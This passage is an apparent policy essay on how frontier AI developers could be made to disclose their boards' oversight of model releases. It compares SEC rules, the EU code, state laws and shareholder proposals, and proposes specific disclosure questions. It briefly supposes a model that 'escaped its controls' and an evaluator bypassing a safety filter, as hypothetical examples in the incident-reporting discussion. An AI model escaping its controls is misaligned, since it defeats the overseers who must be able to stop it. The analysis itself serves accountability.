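That chapter asks each signatory to divide responsibility for severe risks among four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company is presumed to meet the oversight standard if it assigns that role to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. The safety committees at Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation seem likely to qualify. The European code recommends a particular arrangement, which the SEC deliberately avoided doing in both of its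 rules.

Signatories must describe this division of responsibility in a safety framework and give the European Commission's AI Office access to the full text. They have to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code requires the most detail about board oversight, but most of it goes to a regulator rather than the public. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties.

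The federal approach in the United States is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The first minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those standards could determine whether the auditors report to directors or only to managers, and how much the public sees. In financial auditing, by comparison, the outside auditor reports to the board's audit committee, and shareholders get a published opinion.

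| Source of the duty | What a developer must disclose about its board | Who receives it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 407(h) | The board's role in overseeing risk in general | Shareholders and the SEC | Yes |
| Item 106 | Board oversight of cybersecurity risk | Investors and the SEC | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing specific, only internal governance practices | Anyone | Yes, with redactions |
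| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Nothing specific, only internal governance practices | Anyone | Yes, with redactions |
| EU Code of Practice | Which body oversees severe risks | The AI Office | In summary, where necessary |
| White House Accord | Announced steps cover safety teams and auditors | Depends on standards due in January | Not settled |

### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders have tried to get more disclosure through proxy votes. Under Rule 14a-8, a shareholder who has held a modest amount of stock for long enough can put a proposal in the company's proxy statement at the company's expense. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the US federation of labor unions, used the rule to ask several companies for reports on their use of AI and their ethical guidelines. Its proposal won about 37 percent of the vote at Apple. A version at Netflix, which also asked about the board's role in overseeing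 AI, won about 43 percent. A proposal at Amazon that year for a new board committee on AI won only roughly 10 percent. Investors may have been more willing to ask for a report than to tell a board how to organize itself.

Such votes are usually advisory, so they influence directors by embarrassing them. At most frontier developers, the founders can also outvote everyone else. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Musk does at SpaceX. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1 percent extends to shareholder proposals, according to KSL, so a proposal they oppose could win at most 49.9 percent. If it won 20 percent of all votes, it would have two-fifths of the votes outside that 50.1 percent.

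New shareholders must also hold their stock for at least a year before they can submit a proposal under Rule 14a-8, and longer if they own less than $25,000 of it. A buyer in SpaceX's offering could not submit one until June 2027, and someone who bought Anthropic shares on the first day of trading could not do so until November 2027.

Rule 14a-8 may be gone by then. SEC (2026) explained on September 16 that it proposed to rescind the rule because it exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law. It also argued that many of the original justifications had not held up in practice, and that the rule may have discouraged states from writing their own rules. Without it, state law and each company's governing documents would determine which proposals a company must include. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, already allows listed companies to require proposers to own $1 million of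 stock or 3 percent of the voting shares.

Companies that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal out of their proxy materials used to ask the SEC's staff whether it would object, but on August 14 the staff announced that it would withdraw from this role, WilmerHale reports. Under the September proposal, a company could also vote shareholders' proxies on a shareholder proposal it had omitted. It would have to describe the omitted proposal briefly, disclose how it intended to vote, and give shareholders a box to tick if they did not want their votes used this way.

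A related proposal would end the notices that large investors file with the SEC when they write to other shareholders about a vote. A pension fund that wanted Alphabet to explain who on its board can stop a model could still write to the directors, publish its own letter or pay for a proxy campaign, but it would lose the cheapest way to raise the question with every other shareholder. The public has 60 days to comment on each proposal after it appears in the Federal Register, and the SEC must then vote again before either takes effect.

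## Whether a similar rule for frontier AI would tell the public anything

No current rule requires frontier AI developers to tell the public in any detail what their directors do about dangerous models. Several writers want to extend the SEC's approach to cybersecurity disclosure to frontier AI. How much the public learned would depend on which facts developers had to publish and who checked them.

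### Proposals for an AI version of the cybersecurity rule

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) makes the most complete proposal. It would add a section on AI to the 10-K, in which a company would explain how it uses AI, how it tests and monitors its systems, which outside suppliers it depends on, and which managers and directors are accountable. Machine-readable tags would let analysts compare companies' answers. Companies would also use Form 8-K to report material AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans or the sudden loss of an outside model that a product needs.

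They prefer this to rules based on a model's technical power, because courts, investors and boards already know how to apply the materiality test. They also expect markets to reward well-run companies with cheaper capital.

To show that companies now disclose too little, the researchers collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings that mentioned AI between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model classified 4,952 as positive in tone, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Few of the filings mentioned safety. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies use the form largely to announce contracts and results, and the researchers did not compare these filings with ones on other subjects.

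Strauss and colleagues think the cybersecurity rule "seems to have worked," mainly because companies now report attacks faster and in a more comparable way. Jia, in *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*, goes further, writing that investors found the disclosure useful for their decisions. The evidence for this is stronger for reports of attacks than for Item 1C, whose length and detail had no measurable effect on share prices. Jia wanted the SEC to begin with staff guidance on AI, as it did for cybersecurity in 2011, and to issue it before the first frontier developer filed to go public. The SEC had issued no such guidance when Anthropic's registration statement appeared in October 2026.

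A rule for listed companies would also miss OpenAI, which is unlisted. Unlisted companies generally have to report to the SEC once they have enough shareholders on their books, but in 2012 Congress raised the threshold from 500 to 2,000, or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors, and stopped counting employees paid in stock. A fund that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind such funds and cap private fundraising, for example at $1 billion. A simpler solution is to base the disclosure duty on computing power and revenue, as California does.

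Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want state law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, and would order periodic audits. They cite the safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 as evidence that developers' own arrangements fall short. They present Item 407 as a precedent for mandatory committees, but it only requires companies to describe their committees. Under a disclosure rule, a developer without a safety committee could comply by disclosing that it has none.

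### Why disclosure might work better here

There are few enough frontier developers that one person could read everything they publish about their boards, whereas researchers needed software to get through thousands of Item 1C sections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) came close to that kind of reading. It scored developers' published safety policies on set criteria, including how well each company reports its governance structure.

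Frontier developers also have unusual owners and boards. A reader who assumes that the shareholders as a whole elect the directors would be wrong about Anthropic and OpenAI. Even attentive readers make mistakes about these companies. In March 2026, WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026) reported that Anthropic's trust gives outside directors a veto over decisions that conflict with the company's safety mission. The registration statement published in October instead describes a power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A mandatory description is most valuable to readers when it can correct a false belief they already hold.

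Many people besides investors would use the information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's frontier AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma" for legislators, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act early but may leave the public exposed to harm if they wait. Published facts about developers would help them decide whether to act or wait. If five of six developers reported that only their managers can stop a release, for example, a legislature would know that those five boards lacked that power.

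Regulators could hold a developer to its published disclosure, and customers could consider the disclosure when choosing a supplier. Some employees could check it in a way that outsiders can't, because they know whether the safety committee met. A company that overstates its board's role risks an employee objecting, perhaps through the anonymous reporting channel that California requires.

### Objections and replies

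The most likely failure is that developers would all write the same thing. In February 2025 the G7 countries launched a similar but voluntary reporting framework, HAIP, for organizations that develop or use advanced AI. It has 39 mostly open-ended questions, including some on governance and risk management. By late November, 24 organizations had responded, and *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews their reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Many weren't sure which to describe.

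Bogen and colleagues concluded that this freedom made the reports hard to compare, and that public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure good risk management. They also found that reporting was useful inside organizations, for instance by making different teams coordinate. This fits the view that a disclosure rule mainly affects the people who have to write the disclosures.

Legal risk would push developers toward vague wording too. In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). That scrutiny will make companies' lawyers even more careful with numbers.

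Better questions can reduce the problem, but only if they cover the right facts. Version 2.0 of the framework, released in May 2026, replaced the open-ended questions with structured ones. But Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?* that a company could still complete it without naming any AI risk it faces.

A deeper problem is that most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares in the developer. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $5 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $5 billion a year. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $500 million a year, or 0.1 percent of its value. A reasonable investor might ignore a risk that small, in which case the materiality test might not require the company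 to disclose it. The incidents Strauss and colleagues give as examples are all ones that hurt the company's own business.

Companies' existing disclosures fit this pattern. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Among the developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that AI could concentrate power among those who control it, a risk that a panel of experts had rated among the most severe. The sample included only a few general-purpose developers and left out Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not listed when the researchers drew it up.

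The two existing requirements to describe the board's role don't depend on materiality, so a rule for frontier AI wouldn't have to either. But the SEC is unlikely to write a rule meant to protect the public, given its current view of its own powers. A state legislature doesn't face that limit. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers deaths and damage regardless of who suffers them.

An annual report would also be out of date. If a board approved a release in January 2027, the developer's 10-K would first cover the decision in about March 2028. At one release every six weeks, the developer would have released about ten more models by then. The rules on who can stop a release change much more slowly than the models do, so a developer could describe them once a year and report each decision when it releases the model. California already requires frontier developers to publish a transparency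 report with each new model, and the state could require that report to include a few lines on the board's part in the decision.

Developers may reply that such details would reveal secrets. Secrecy is justified for how a company protects its models from theft, or which step toward a biological weapon a model helped with, but not for how many releases the directors reviewed, which no attacker could use. Commercial secrets are harder to separate from what can be published, because competitors could learn from a reported delay that a model was in trouble. The news would be much less useful to them if the company reported the delay only after releasing the model.

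Finally, a clear description of bad oversight may reassure readers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, 75 percent for how well it reports its governance structure, because it sets out the duties of its "Governance Board" very clearly. That board's members are all company officials (the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel), but a reader who skims the text could easily take them for directors.

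Disclosing a board's real powers can also mislead readers. OpenAI's safety committee can veto a release, but the legal scholar Fried argues, according to Fortune, that its members are "not really constrained" any more than the company's directors were in 2023. Fried notes that Altman selected the current board. When the SEC's advisers recommended disclosure of how boards oversee AI, Commissioner Peirce warned that it could lead companies to create "a superfluous AI oversight function," according to The D&O Diary (2025).

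These are arguments against asking only about structure, because readers also need to know whether directors have used their powers. Some developers might truthfully report that their boards play no part in releases. That answer would give nobody false comfort, and The D&O Diary thinks investors would want to know it.

### How frontier AI differs from cybersecurity

The SEC's cybersecurity rule is the obvious model, but companies and readers had resources for it that they mostly lack for frontier AI.

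| | Cybersecurity | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | NIST's framework, which most large companies claim to follow | General standards for managing AI, but each developer sets its own limits for dangerous capabilities |
| Record of incidents | Public reports on Form 8-K and many studies of past breaches | Reports to state agencies, which are not public in California |
| Outside checks | Testers, insurers and customers | A few evaluators, who often don't report how much access they had |
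| Companies covered | Thousands | About a dozen |

Standards matter because a reader can turn a company's claim to follow one into a checklist. Saeri and colleagues describe two candidates for AI in general. NIST's AI framework lists 72 kinds of practice. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, requires a company to list every control and justify in writing why it has adopted or left out each one. A company could not meet that requirement by claiming to be "informed by" the standard. But neither specifies how dangerous a model must be before its developer should hold it back.

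Annual reports contain even less about actual incidents. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used a language model to search 9,821 annual reports of UK companies and found descriptions of actual harm from AI in only seven. It attributes the low number to companies reporting incidents elsewhere, not to a lack of incidents. The worst risks may not have caused any incidents yet. Researchers can compare what companies wrote about cybersecurity with the breaches they later suffered, though the results so far are weak. With frontier AI, it could take a catastrophe to show that a reassuring description was wrong.

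Because there are few frontier developers, readers could follow each one closely from year to year, and the people drafting disclosures would have fewer examples to copy. But a dozen companies are too few for the statistical tests that researchers have run on Item 1C, so nobody could show that developers with fuller descriptions are generally safer. To be useful, the disclosures would have to contain individual facts that are informative without any comparison.

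### Which facts a weak board could not report

The best test of a proposed question is whether a badly overseen developer could truthfully give the same answer as a well-overseen one. The table applies this test to five questions a rule might include.

| Question | Could a weakly overseen developer give the same answer? | What would make the answer harder to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the board discuss releases? | Yes, by adding an item to the agenda | Giving the number of releases, and how many the board discussed before the decision |
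| Can directors stop a release? | Only if managers have really given up control | Naming anyone who can overrule or replace those directors |
| Do directors get outside evaluators' reports directly? | Yes, if directors receive the reports and ignore them | Reporting whether evaluators meet directors without managers |
| Which decisions did the board change? | Rarely, because a change costs managers something | Giving the date, the reason and the length of any delay |
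| Who confirmed these answers? | Not if the person is independent and saw the minutes | Naming the person and the records examined |

The number of discussions is the easiest figure to inflate. A developer that released twelve models could report four discussions whether its directors reviewed four of the models in advance or heard about all twelve at quarterly lunches. If the developer also published the number of releases, readers could at least see how many release decisions the directors missed.

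A lawyer can check a company's governing documents to see whether its directors have the power to stop a release. That power is hard to fake, since a founder who wants the last word cannot claim that the directors have it. But having the power doesn't show that the directors would use it, and it means little if the chief executive can replace them.

Direct access to evaluators matters because managers may soften bad news before it reaches directors, as security chiefs said many in their own profession do. A director who reads the evaluator's own report avoids this problem, but must understand the report to learn much from it.

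Decisions that the board changed are the most informative item, but a report of no changes is ambiguous. The managers may have proposed only safe releases, or the directors may have approved everything put before them. If readers treated zero as a bad sign, some boards would ask for trivial changes to avoid it, such as an extra paragraph in a safety report. The reason for each delay and its length therefore matter, because they help readers tell trivial changes from substantial ones.

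Readers would learn nothing about oversight from the outside auditor's confirmation alone, but they would have more reason to trust the other four answers. Confirmation would also make vague wording less useful to the company, because the auditor could not check a claim like "regular updates," and a rule could require the company to publish only claims that the auditor had been able to check.

All five questions would miss internal use if they covered only public releases. Developers use their best models internally first, including to build the next ones. In California, a developer's published framework must cover the catastrophic risks of such use, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that developers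 also disclose how they use AI to develop new models. A rule on boards could likewise require developers to disclose whether directors approve the internal use of a new model.

### Two answers to the same question

Suppose a rule asked a developer what part its board played in decisions to release models during the year. An imaginary developer might answer:

> Our board is committed to the safe development of AI. Its Safety Committee helps oversee risks related to the release of our models. The committee receives regular updates from management and consults outside experts where appropriate. We believe that this structure provides effective oversight.

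It might instead answer:

> We released seven models. The Safety Committee discussed four of them before release and learned of the other three afterwards. The committee can stop a release by majority vote, and only the full board can overrule it. The committee cannot stop internal use. It received the outside evaluator's full reports on all seven models and met the evaluator twice without managers. In May it delayed one release by 19 days, until engineers repaired a filter that the evaluator had bypassed. In October one of its three members voted to delay another release, which went ahead. Our outside auditor checked this paragraph against the committee's minutes.

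A developer whose committee met once for ten minutes could truthfully publish the first answer. A company with excellent directors could publish the same answer, so readers learn almost nothing from it.

The second answer is more useful partly because some of it is unflattering. Readers learn that the directors did not see three of the seven models before release, have no say over internal use and once disagreed. An investor could ask the directors why they missed those three models. A legislator could ask whether the law should cover internal use, and an employee who remembered the May delay differently could dispute the stated date. The answer would be of little help to an attacker because engineers repaired the filter before the release.

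The answer that reports the October vote and the three missed releases does not let a reader judge how well the directors understood what they approved. A developer would not write that answer voluntarily, since its lawyers would strike out both details. A rule copied from Item 106 would not produce it either, because the first answer would come close to satisfying the rule. The public would learn something only from a rule with narrow questions that developers had to answer whether or not the facts were flattering.

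### Incident reports, confidential reports and outside assessors

Some of what readers want to know may come more reliably from other sources, such as incident reports. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In California, a developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert the appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours (Chambers).

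An incident report describes a specific event, so it is hard to fill with standard phrases. It can also show that a published description was wrong. If a company reports that a model escaped its controls in March, readers can ask what the safety committee knew in February. But incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, and their number is a poor measure of safety because a developer that monitors its models carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't look. California's reports are not public, Saeri and colleagues note, so outsiders currently can't use them to check anything.

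Confidential reports to a regulator solve the problem of secrecy, because a developer can hand over test results, minutes and security plans that it could never publish. An official can also ask follow-up questions until the answers are specific. With about a dozen developers, a regulator could examine every one, which would not be possible for the thousands of companies that file an Item 1C.

The public then has to trust the regulator. The public read the Federal Reserve supervisors' criticism of Silicon Valley Bank's board only after the bank had failed. Saeri and colleagues argue that confidential reporting should complement public disclosure, because only a public record lets investors and researchers compare companies over time. Singer and colleagues would combine the two by having companies publish their practices and the evidence behind them, and having government bodies verify the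 claims. They think California still needs more capable outside assessors for this to work.

Assessors who publish their findings come closest to giving the public both the detail and the check. The six companies that agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord may provide something similar, depending on the standards due in January. In December 2026 the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a US exchange, asked the SEC to approve standards requiring an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). Tim O'Reilly, who co-wrote the proposal to copy the cybersecurity rule, is an investor in the exchange. An exchange's standards normally bind only the companies listed on it. SpaceX and Anthropic are listed on Nasdaq, and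 OpenAI is not listed anywhere.

Published assessments can be as uninformative as annual reports. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing reports on AI evaluations and found that most omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model. It proposes that every report state who the auditors are, what they examined, what methods they used, what resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Without this information, readers can't tell a thorough examination from a brief one that the developer paid for and controlled.

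Most evaluators also test models rather than boards. They can report that a model helped with a cyberattack, but they can't say whether any director saw that result before release unless the developer lets them read the board's minutes.
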